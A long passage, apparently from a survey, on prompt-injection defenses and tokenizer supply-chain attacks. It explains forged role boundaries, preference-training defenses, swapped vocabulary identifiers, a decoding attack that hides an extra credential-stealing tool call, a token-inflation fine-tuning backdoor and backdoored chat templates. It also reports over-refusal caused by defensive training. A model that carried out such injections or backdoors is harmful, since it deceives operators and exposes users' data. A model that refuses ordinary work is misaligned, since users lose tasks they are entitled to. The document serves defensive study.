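| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models followed the fake user about as often as the real one. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Attackers in these tests could insert any text, whereas some real tools filter it.

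A model could avoid misidentifying who sent a piece of text by finding the last control token and reading the role written after it. Edelman and colleagues argue that training gives it little reason to learn this rule, because easier clues almost always give the right answer. For example, short requests usually come from users, and structured records usually come from tools. When the researchers asked models who had sent a piece of text, Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about messages with a misleading style but failed on fake boundaries. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style.

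Training a model to resist one kind of misleading clue may leave it vulnerable to the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.5 27B to resist misleading style and another to resist fake boundaries. Each version did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. But training on fake boundaries gave no protection against misleading style, and training on style raised accuracy on a few kinds of fake boundary to at most 36.2%.

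The operator's software can always identify which text came from a tool, so it can detect when the model mistakes the source. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether the model is treating each token as tool output. The software raises an alarm if part of a tool result registers as the user's words. The probe separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly, although its training conversations consisted of random tokens. Asking the model who sent the text was less reliable, because an attacker can instruct it to answer wrongly. The probe can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone.

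### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Another approach is to train a model to follow instructions only from trusted parts of the prompt. StruQ (structured queries) was an early version. As *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains, a front end puts instructions and data into separate channels, and fine-tuning teaches the model to obey only the instruction channel. The training examples have an extra instruction hidden in the data, and the desired answer ignores it. StruQ's successor, SecAlign, also shows the model an undesired answer that obeys the hidden instruction, according to *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025).

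SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Write x for a prompt with an injection, g for the good answer and b for the bad one. Training minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(g | x) / π₀(g | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good answer more strongly than the original did.

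*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include developers of StruQ and SecAlign, points out a flaw in the formula. The formula compares the new model with the original on the injected prompt, where the original behaves badly. SecPO replaces π₀(g | x) and π₀(b | x) with the original model's probabilities when the injection is absent.

Suppose the original model favours the bad answer by 8 to 1 on a prompt with the injection, and the good answer by 1,000 to 1 without it. A half-trained model that favours the good answer by 8 to 1 on the injected prompt has improved 64-fold by SecAlign's standard, but by SecPO's standard its odds are still 125 times lower than the original's on a clean prompt. With β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, SecPO would push the model about 1.6 times as hard on this example as SecAlign would.

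SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, another language model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and the best of the 240 goes into the training data. The table compares SecPO with Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, on Qwen3.6 27B.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
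| General tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| DTaP agent tasks, fixed strong attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Meta-SecAlign looked nearly secure against the fixed AgentDojo attack but hardly helped against attackers who adapted. The adaptive attacks in the table used a genetic search from Nasr and colleagues, which SecPO resisted even though its training did not include that method. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90, while average scores on six ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. Training a smaller Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the attacks produced during training can be reused for other models.

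Chen and colleagues assume that data can't escape from its own part of the prompt. SecPO therefore depends on a tokenizer or library that prevents forged control tokens, as nameless tokenization does.

Many of the attacks that still worked looked like a normal part of the job. According to a project's instructions in one attack, its tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran an extra file with weak cryptography. The agent did so and also completed the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent still completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

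Delayed instructions are another weakness, at least for the older method. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Meta-SecAlign reduced the success of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero, but 11.8% of injections triggered by a later user message still worked. By then the malicious instruction was part of the conversation's history, and the new message came from a trusted source.

### Ranking instructions by role

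The instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow the whole ranking of roles, not only to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable answers. B₀ contains every possible answer, and Cᵢ contains the answers that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the ranking,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

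If the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format) and the developer asks for the word "kiwi", the model should write JSON that contains "kiwi". If the user then asks for ordinary prose, no answer can follow all three instructions, and the model should ignore the user's request.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind. An attacking model wrote the lower-ranked message, and a short program checked whether the answer obeyed the higher-ranked one. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. After training, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

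Ranking instructions by source helps only if the model correctly identifies who wrote each one. The fake user messages in Edelman and colleagues' tests exploit this ranking, because a model that has learned to put users above tools will also put an attacker above tools if it mistakes the attacker for the user.

### Marking the role of every token

Segment embeddings add role information to every token's vector, so the model doesn't have to rely only on markers at the edges of a message. ASIDE, a related method, represents instructions and data with different vectors. Yang and colleagues compared the two on versions of the same model, using fixed attacks and ordinary tokenization.

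| Measure | No separation | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Instruction alone | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged system message | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Segment embeddings lowered accuracy by only one point but gave weaker protection. Adding nameless tokenization to segment embeddings reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised the rate for forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. An operator would therefore need to test any combination of defenses before using it.

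### Losing legitimate text

A model can resist an injection by treating it as data or by ignoring it. The difference matters in translation, where the user wants every sentence translated, including commands. Most tests count both as successful defences, so Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 examples in which the answer shows how the model handled the injection. In one, the model must list the universities in a text that also contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

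The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A model can obey an instruction and also treat it as data, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

Every defence made the model ignore more text, though SecAlign also made it correctly treat more text as data. The attacks were fixed, so these figures don't show how well the defences resist an attacker who adapts. SecPO's training likewise rewards answers that ignore injected text. Chen and colleagues did not directly test whether the model preserves such text when a task requires it.

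Hermon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the application. If α is the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, dropping it is the better choice when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing a harmless passage and C_sec is the cost of obeying a harmful one. For a payment agent, obeying an attack might be nine times as costly as losing a sentence, so it should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. If a translator's costs are the other way round, the threshold is 90%.

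Defensive training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links these refusals to shortcuts that models learn during the training. On AgentDyn, a set of harmless tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, Chen and colleagues measured a completion rate of 70.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the difference to excessive refusals.

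Better training examples can make a model less likely to ignore text that it should treat as data. Hermon and colleagues trained SecAlign further on examples that ranked treating injected text as data above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. On document editing, a task not included in this training, the share of injected passages that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed fewer than 1%.

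## Tampering with the tokenizer or the model's token habits

Re-encoding, text cleaning and nameless tokenization all rely on the operator's tokenizer to produce the right identifiers. An attacker who can edit that tokenizer doesn't have to change the prompt. The vocabulary is usually a plain text file, so it is much easier to edit than the model's weights. Developers also reuse tokenizers for many models and seldom change them when they retrain a model.

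### Giving "deny" the number of "allow"

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example that uses BERT, an older language model. BERT's tokenizer turns "deny all unauthorized users" into

101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102

The first and last numbers are control tokens, and 9772 stands for "deny". The vocabulary file gives "allow" the number 3499. If an attacker changes the number for "deny" to 3499 as well, the sentence becomes

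101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102

The weights are unchanged, so the model still interprets 3499 as "allow", as it learned in training. It therefore receives an instruction to allow all unauthorized users, while a log that stores only text shows an instruction to deny them.

This edit leaves two words with the number 3499 and none with 9772, so the tokenizer may turn 3499 back into either word. An attacker can avoid this ambiguity by swapping the two numbers. If the model then repeats its instruction, it outputs 3499, its number for "allow", but the tokenizer converts that to "deny", so the reply looks correct.

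Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, used swaps like this against nine language models. In one example, a translation program turned a sentence about an unpopular president into one about a popular president. They also made a tokenizer insert an extra token before a person's name, so a program that lists the names in a text missed that name.

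### Changing the output

The attacker can also interfere with decoding, the step that turns the model's answer back into text. In NVIDIA's example, the model correctly answers with 9772, but the tokenizer prints "allow". Refusal training can't prevent this, because the model's answer was right. An output filter receives the altered text but would not normally block an ordinary word.

Decoding attacks are most dangerous for agents, because other software acts on what they write. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes three demonstrations, each of which changed a single vocabulary string. One change sent the agent's web requests through an attacker's server, and another replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file. The third added a second tool call to every genuine one. The extra call sent the user's credentials to the attacker's server, which replied with a prompt injection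 telling the model not to mention the call. The user's own request still went through normally.

Fine-tuning leaves the vocabulary as it is, so a tampered tokenizer can spread to every model that developers build on the original.

Encoding and decoding attacks both require the ability to write to the tokenizer file before the software loads it. The attacker might edit the publisher's online copy, the copy on the victim's computer, or the copy that engineers put on a server when they build it. The attacker could also change a setting so that the software loads a different file. Breaking into a system to do any of this may be a crime in itself. Someone without access to the victim's systems can publish an altered copy of a popular model and wait for people to download it.

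### Making the same text take more tokens

An edited tokenizer can also make a model more expensive to run. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, Verma and Zhang altered the merge rules for five small, older models. English text went from 0.32 tokens per character to between 0.64 and 0.73, about double or more. With one of the models, a limit of 4,000 tokens left room for about 5,900 characters instead of 12,500. They didn't measure whether the models' answers got worse. They point out that the same thing can happen by accident, such as when an engineer copies a tokenizer from another project.

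*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that has a similar effect on a model's answers without changing the tokenizer. In its scenario, a company hires a contractor to fine-tune a model, and the contractor secretly trains it to write ordinary answers in needlessly many tokens. The text looks normal, but a model generates one token at a time, so every extra token adds computation. In one example, "She is as beautiful as a rainbow." takes 8 tokens in its canonical split and 19 from the altered model, which uses 7 for "beautiful" alone.

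FragToken raises the cost of running a model. It does not bypass the model's safeguards.

The obvious way to build such a model is to train it on answers split into the smallest possible pieces. With Llama 3.1 8B, this made answers about four times as long in tokens, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 58.0%, which an operator would probably notice. FragToken splits the answers less severely:

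1. The original model answers a set of ordinary prompts. Because it will train on its own answers, it has to learn only the new splits and not new content.
2. A program splits each answer into the smallest pieces the vocabulary allows. It divides the number of pieces by the number of canonical tokens to get a ratio R, and discards answers with a low R.
3. It sets a target length for each remaining answer, as a multiple ρ of the canonical length.
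4. It joins pieces together again until the answer is down to the target length. It follows the tokenizer's merge rules in their usual order and never joins pieces from different canonical tokens. "Considered", for example, can end up as con+side+red.
5. It fine-tunes the model on the resulting identifiers.

The target is

ρ = 1 + (1 − β)(R − 1)

where β is the share of the extra tokens that the program removes again. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5 and kept ρ between 2 and 5. The average R was 4.55, which gives a target of 1 + 0.5 × 3.55, or about 2.8. An answer of 100 canonical tokens would then become 278 tokens.

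The table shows results on three tests, one of mathematics and two of everyday and scientific knowledge. The inflation ratio is the number of tokens the model generated divided by the number in the canonical split of the same text.

| Model | Inflation ratio | Average accuracy | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.9% → 80.4% | 84.5% → 78.5% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 2.23 | 82.3% → 81.6% | 79.9% → 74.7% |
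| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.5% → 82.1% | 88.7% → 83.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7% → 75.4% | 81.7% → 78.7% |

Average accuracy hardly fell, but accuracy in mathematics dropped by 3 to 6 points. OLMo 2's average rose, mostly because its science test score went from 50.6% to 71.2%. The cause is unclear, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers had almost no effect.

On Llama 3.1, the time per question roughly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.86 seconds. In a separate trial with 50 everyday prompts, generation took 2.44 times as long, although the answers were 10% shorter in characters. Those prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the slowdown on other tasks may be closer to double.

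Most earlier attacks on running costs need a special prompt or trigger, so they have little effect when most users are genuine. When a tenth of the requests were attacks, the most effective of these methods multiplied total generation time by 1.88, and most of the others increased it by much less. FragToken instead slows the answers to everyone's requests. Five checks for strange prompts and repetitive answers together flagged 18% of its exchanges, compared with 22% for the unaltered model, so they did not help detect it.

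### Checking a file's hash

The standard way to detect a changed file is to compare its hash, a short value computed from its contents, with the original's. Suppose a tokenizer file contains only the numbers for "deny" and "allow", in that order. A toy hash program multiplies the first number by 31, adds the second, and keeps the remainder after division by 10,007.

| File | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
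| Original | 9772 × 31 + 3499 = 306,431 | 6221 |
| "Deny" changed to 3499 | 3499 × 31 + 3499 = 111,968 | 1891 |
| Numbers swapped | 3499 × 31 + 9772 = 118,241 | 8164 |

The operator records 6221 when approving the file. Each time the software loads the file, it repeats the calculation and stops if the result differs, so it rejects both altered versions. An attacker could easily find another file with the toy hash 6221, because there are only 10,007 possible values. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

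Verma and Zhang recommend recording a hash of every tokenizer file, including the merge rules and settings, and checking the files against it before a release and whenever the model loads. The check at loading matters because an attacker may change the local copy after the operator has approved it.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A hash helps only if the operator can trust the recorded value. Someone who takes over a publisher's web page can replace both the file and the hash posted beside it. A digital signature prevents this as long as the intruder doesn't have the publisher's secret key.

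*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model, including the tokenizer, and signs the list. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed a listed file, verification fails. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

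Operators can also pin a version, so that their software requests one exact version of a model instead of the newest one. Later changes to the publisher's page then don't reach them automatically. Few developers seem to pin versions. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* examined 1,668 public software projects that use models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. It rated 1,618 unsafe because their model files could change without warning, 48 partly safe, and two safe.

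### Checks on a running system

An operator can test whether encoding and decoding agree by turning each word in the vocabulary into its identifier and back. NVIDIA's edit fails this test because "deny" and "allow" both become 3499, which can turn back into only one of them. The test cannot replace a hash, however, because it misses a swap of the two identifiers, in which "deny" becomes 3499 and 3499 becomes "deny" again.

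Logs should contain token identifiers as well as text, so that an investigator can run the text through a clean copy of the tokenizer and compare the identifiers. In NVIDIA's example, the clean copy would give 9772 for "deny" where the log shows 3499. The same comparison works for the model's answers if the log contains the identifiers that the model itself produced.

Counting tokens helps detect attacks that raise costs. Verma and Zhang suggest an alert when the number of tokens per character differs from its normal level by more than 10% to 15%. FragToken roughly doubles that number in the model's answers, so it should trigger the alert. A more exact test is to convert each answer to text, tokenize it again and compare the new token count with the original. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the ratio of the two counts was 1.00 for unaltered models, but none of the five checks they tried used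 this comparison.

### Files that were malicious when the publisher signed them

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was safe when it was signed. FragToken's contractor could validly sign the altered model, and the model's hash would match on every check. The customer can't detect the tampering by comparing the weights with the original model's either, because fine-tuning is supposed to change them. In the SolarWinds attack on business software, malicious code went undetected for months partly because it carried a valid signature (Pearcy, 2025, *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*).

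Operators therefore also need to inspect a file's contents, but the tools for this are immature. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) reported in May that no public scanner existed for altered vocabularies. Scanners have also missed altered chat templates. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) wrote templates that worked normally until a certain phrase appeared in the user's message, then added hidden instructions to the prompt. Across 18 models, these instructions could reduce accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. They uploaded several models with such templates to Hugging Face, and its security scans raised no warning.

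Comparing a template with the official one reveals the added lines. But many companies adapt templates for good reasons, so rejecting every difference would cause frequent false alarms. A scanner could instead look for suspicious combinations, such as code that checks for a particular phrase and then adds a new system message, although an attacker could disguise these.

Even careful testing can miss an attack that works only after a developer combines two models. Developers sometimes transfer the vocabulary of one model, the donor, to another, the base. The base has no vectors for tokens that only the donor knows, so a program builds them from tokens that both models share:

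Donor: x ≈ Σ cⱼdⱼ
Base: x′ = Σ cⱼbⱼ

Here dⱼ and bⱼ are the donor's and base's vectors for shared token j, and x is the donor's vector for the token to be transferred. The program finds coefficients cⱼ that reproduce x from the donor's vectors dⱼ, then applies them to the base's vectors bⱼ to make x′. Because the two models arrange their vectors differently, x can have almost no effect in the donor while x′ has a strong effect in the base.

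Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, used this to design tokens that the donor model hardly ever produced but the base model produced often. This let them insert text of their choice into the base model's answers, for example to make the model useless or embarrassing. A single Gemma 2 donor worked against 13 other models, with a different added token for each. Tests of the donor would have found nothing unusual, so developers also need to test the combined model.

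### Known attacks

No publicly documented attack seems to have involved altering a tokenizer's vocabulary or training a model to waste tokens. The closest known cases involve chat templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a late November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two uploaders, with 2,428 downloads in total. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times.

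One uploader's template responded to a trigger phrase by adding a false system instruction that told an agent to download and run a script. The other uploader had hidden a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of two model files, in a part that the software for running models doesn't read. On 26 November, this uploader rewrote both templates so that the models would tell users to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the new template but still had the hidden program on their computer. The uploader could also have given both versions a valid signature.

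## Signing, authenticating and encrypting prompts

An operator can sign a prompt much as a publisher signs a tokenizer file. Researchers have proposed this to distinguish an operator's instructions from a stranger's text. This kind of authentication lets a program check who issued a text and whether anyone has changed it since. Other proposals encrypt prompts so that only someone with the right key can read them, but neither encryption nor authentication shows that a prompt is harmless.

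Anyone can check a digital signature with the issuer's public key. A message authentication code (MAC) uses a single secret key for both signing and checking. It is faster, but anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one, so a MAC can't prove to an outsider who wrote the text.

### A signed instruction beside an unsigned review

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses the example of a program that rates restaurants. The operator's instruction tells the model to rate each review from 1 to 5. One visitor's review ends with a false end marker and an invented system note that demands a rating of 100. The operator can mark the real instruction by signing it. The numbers here are far too small to be secure, but the steps are realistic:

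1. The operator keeps the number 2753 as a private key and publishes 17 and 3233 as the public key.
2. A hash program turns the instruction, together with the label "trusted", into a number, say 2790.
3. The operator raises 2790 to the power 2753 and divides by 3233. The remainder, 65, is the signature.
4. Before the prompt reaches the model, a checking program hashes the instruction and its label again. It also raises 65 to the power 17 and divides by 3233, which leaves 2790. The numbers match, so the program accepts the instruction as the operator's.
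5. The review has no signature, so the program labels it untrusted. If the visitor copies the 65 onto the invented system note, the program hashes the note and gets some other number, such as 1004. This doesn't match 2790, so the program rejects the note.

This method is called RSA. Anyone who works out that 3233 is 53 × 61 can calculate the private key, so real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

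The program can now identify which text came from the operator. But to rate the review, the model still has to read all of it, including the invented note, and it may still follow the note. Some proposals rely on the model to treat the operator's text and the review differently. Others use a program outside the model to block any action that nobody authorised, whatever the model outputs.

### Marks that the model has to respect

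*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an early proposal, replaces sensitive commands with secret code words. When a user asks an assistant to delete a file, a separate language model changes "delete" to "toeowx". The assistant's own model issues the real delete command only when it receives the code word. If an email contains an instruction to delete everything, the ordinary word "delete" produces an invalid command.

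Unlike a digital signature, the code word isn't tied to a particular sentence or author, so anyone who learns it can use it in any command. Suo tested commands that were direct, multilingual, reworded or only implied. No attack succeeded on GPT-4 or on ChatGLM-6B, a small model given extra training for the task. GPT-4 obeyed every genuine command, while ChatGLM-6B obeyed 87% of the direct ones and 73% of the multilingual ones. The paper doesn't give the number of commands, but the percentages fit groups of 15 or 30. The attackers used only ordinary commands, so the results don't cover an attacker who gets the model to reveal the code word.

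In *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a program uses a MAC to compute five new secret tags for each request. In the prompt, one tag encloses the user's instruction and another encloses text from outside. The other three enclose the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answers to anything else. The model may answer an injected instruction, as long as it puts the answer in the last of these tags. A simple program then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest. An attacker can't write the tags into a document in advance because they don't exist until the request is made.

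The tests used 100 examples for each of three kinds of injected task, and the attackers knew how the defence worked but did not know the tags. None of the attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5, where between 61% and 84% had succeeded without a defence. On Llama 3 8B, between 26% and 34% still succeeded, compared with 60% to 98% without a defence. In another 510 cases, in which agents used simulated tools, FATH stopped every attack on both models. However, the average rating of answers fell from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama 3.

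The secret tags seem to matter less than the instruction to sort the answers. The adaptive attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the tags and 34% to 56% of the time without the sorting instruction.

FATH's parser can verify that an answer stands between the right tags, but the model generates what goes between them. Because the model has the tags, an attacker can get it to put an injected answer there without knowing them. Both models in the original tests are now outdated, but newer ones have the same weakness. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that injected answers reached the trusted part of the output in 5% to 54% of tests on GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending on the model and the attack.

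Peh's design uses real digital signatures. It wraps every piece of a prompt in a "fence", a pair of tags that give its type, its level of trust and, optionally, its source and the time. The signature covers both the text and these labels. The design also signs untrusted text, such as the restaurant review, so that nobody can relabel it later. A gateway checks every fence and rejects the whole prompt if any check fails. The model doesn't check signatures. It receives the labels as text, with an instruction to ignore commands in untrusted fences.

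In October 2025, Peh tried 150 injections on each of two models, with and without fences. Without fences, 119 succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 141 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while none succeeded on either model with fences. The signatures can't have caused this difference, because none of the 300 attacks tried to forge a fence and so the gateway had no forgeries to reject. Only the fenced prompts included the instruction to ignore untrusted commands, which may explain the whole effect. A fairer test would have given the unfenced prompts the same instruction, with unsigned labels.

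Peh tested forgery separately with a single fake fence, which the gateway rejected. A sound signature method should reject forgeries, so having only one attempt matters less here. Signing and checking took about 2.2 milliseconds per request.

An attacker could also copy an old fence whole and reuse it, because the published checking procedure verifies the signature but not the time. The attacker could repeat only instructions the operator had once signed, but an outdated instruction can still do damage. Because a fake fence causes the whole prompt to be rejected, anyone who can post a review can stop the program from working by including one. Peh leaves such denial-of-service attacks out of scope. A loose imitation of a fence could also get through as part of the review and mislead the model, much as misspelled control tokens do.

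Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose a broader framework that puts a short hash into the tags around each input. A program can reject an input if the hash doesn't match, and the prompt instructs the model to distrust the text between the tags. An attacker who changes the text can also replace a plain hash, as with a tokenizer file. Neelou and colleagues compare their hashes to MACs, so they may intend to use a secret key. They report no experiments and acknowledge that models may interpret the rules differently and that small models may not follow them reliably.

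A2AS also includes "behaviour certificates", which list the tools and files an agent may use. Software enforces these lists, so they work even if the model ignores its instructions.

### Permissions that a program enforces

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) attaches a list of permissions to each request, and a server checks the list before carrying out any action. The name is misleading because the protection doesn't come from hiding the prompt.

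In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a sandwich recipe, and the assistant reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. Reading a page requires only a low level of permission, so the server allows it. Sending a password requires a high level, which the user has only if they entered a password on the device in the last five minutes. The server therefore refuses to send the email or asks the user to confirm it, even though the injection fooled the model.

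To detect altered permissions, the request also carries a public key, which must match the private key the server holds for that set of permissions. But a public key isn't secret, so an attacker could copy both the key and the higher permissions from another request. A secure version would need a signature that covers both the permissions and the request.

Chan describes three scenarios but doesn't measure how well the design works. Chan acknowledges that an attack can still succeed if the current permissions allow the harmful action. If the user in the example had entered the password a minute earlier, the email might have been sent. The design also determines permissions on the user's own device, which makes it a weak defence against a hostile user who controls that device.

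An agent often turns one request into many. Asked to analyse sales data, it may write itself new prompts to find a report, open it and extract some figures, and an injection can influence any of them. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, therefore have the agent sign every prompt along with its lineage, meaning the prompt it came from and the user's original request. Each prompt also carries a policy with a set A of allowed resources, a set D of denied ones, and constraints such as "read only". A new prompt inherits its policy by the rules

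A(new) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)
D(new) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

Suppose the user's request allows access to sales and payroll data, the tool allows access to sales data and email, and the company allows access to all three resources. The new prompt may then use only the sales data, because it is the only resource that all three policies allow. If any policy denies the sales data, the prompt may use nothing.

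Before a tool runs, a checking program verifies the signature and applies the combined policy. Because policies are combined by intersection, permissions can only shrink as prompts give rise to other prompts. Rajagopalan and Rao prove this and three related results: a denial applies to all later prompts, the chain of prompts has a maximum length, and no combination of tools can get around a denial in the original request. Their system also numbers each state of the agent's memory so an attacker can't reuse an old signed request.

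They report that the system detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms, and that it slowed operation by 1.8%. This is weak evidence, because they don't say how many attacks they tried and they leave the full details of the evaluation for appendices to be added if the paper is accepted. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends. One of the six categories is reworded attacks, which the system defends against by scoring how far a prompt has drifted from the original request. A language model can compute this score, so it comes with no cryptographic guarantee.

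The theorems also depend on a good policy. In one of the paper's examples, the policy denies any file with "credential" in its name, and the system is supposed to block a file called "cred.txt", but an ordinary pattern match would let that file through. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing the biggest limitation of their approach. They also acknowledge that the approach does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

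### A signed plan for every step

Weng and colleagues go further and have a person sign the whole plan in advance. Their system, Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), is for routine office work such as quarterly reports. An employee writes down each step with its tool and permitted arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent can still read documents and propose actions, but a gate outside the model carries out only the actions that fit the current step.

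One signature covers the entire plan. Let T₁ to T_k be the steps, H a hash function, and ‖ the joining of two texts. The staff member's software works backwards from the last step:

B_k = T_k ‖ 0
B_i = T_i ‖ H(B_{i+1}) for i = k − 1, …, 1

Each block contains a step and the hash of the next block. The staff member signs the hash of the first block, H(B₁), together with the number of steps, k. Changing step 4 would change the hash stored in block 3, which would change the hash stored in block 2, and so on up to the signed value. The gate checks the signature first, then each block as the work proceeds.

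In a test with five-step plans, a version that checked only the signature at the start let the agent carry out plans with swapped, altered or added steps. Checking the hashes exposed the changes, but the gate prevented unauthorised actions only when it also compared each action with the signed step.

The gate allows an action a at step i only if the signature is valid, the block's hash is correct, and a satisfies the conditions in T_i. The main theorem is

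Pr[the gate allows a, and a fits no released step] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ measures the strength of the cryptography, roughly the length of the hashes and keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks too quickly as λ grows for an attacker to exploit. In the proof, an attacker must forge a signature to submit a false plan, or find a different block with the same hash to change a step. Text outside the signed plan can influence what the agent proposes, but it can't add a step to the plan.

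The theorem assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find matching hashes, that staff keep their keys safe, that the cryptographic server's hardware is trustworthy, and that all untrusted text stays outside the signed plan. It assumes nothing about the model, which the attacker may control completely.

Weng and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They don't state the number of cases, but the percentages are consistent with 36 for each model. Each cell shows the result without the gate, then with it.

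| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0.0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0.0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.0% → 0.0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the gate allows only the actions in the plan. The remaining 8.3% on GPT-4o-mini came from an injection that succeeded if the answer mentioned a certain hotel, and the gate doesn't check what the model writes to the user.

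In another test of 85 cases, the injection changed only the tool's arguments, for example to pay $500 to a stranger instead of $85 to a utility company. Without the gate, the attack worked in every case on GPT-4o-mini, in 51.8% on DeepSeek-Chat and in 9.4% on GPT-5 with reasoning. The GPT-5 figure understates the risk because the model produced a usable payment instruction in only 12 of the 85 cases, and 8 of those followed the attacker. With the gate, no altered payment went through on any of the models.

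Weng and colleagues also used GCG to search for adversarial strings for 100 instructions. Without the gate, the strings raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 3% to 84%. With the gate, the success rate was zero, although the model still tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases.

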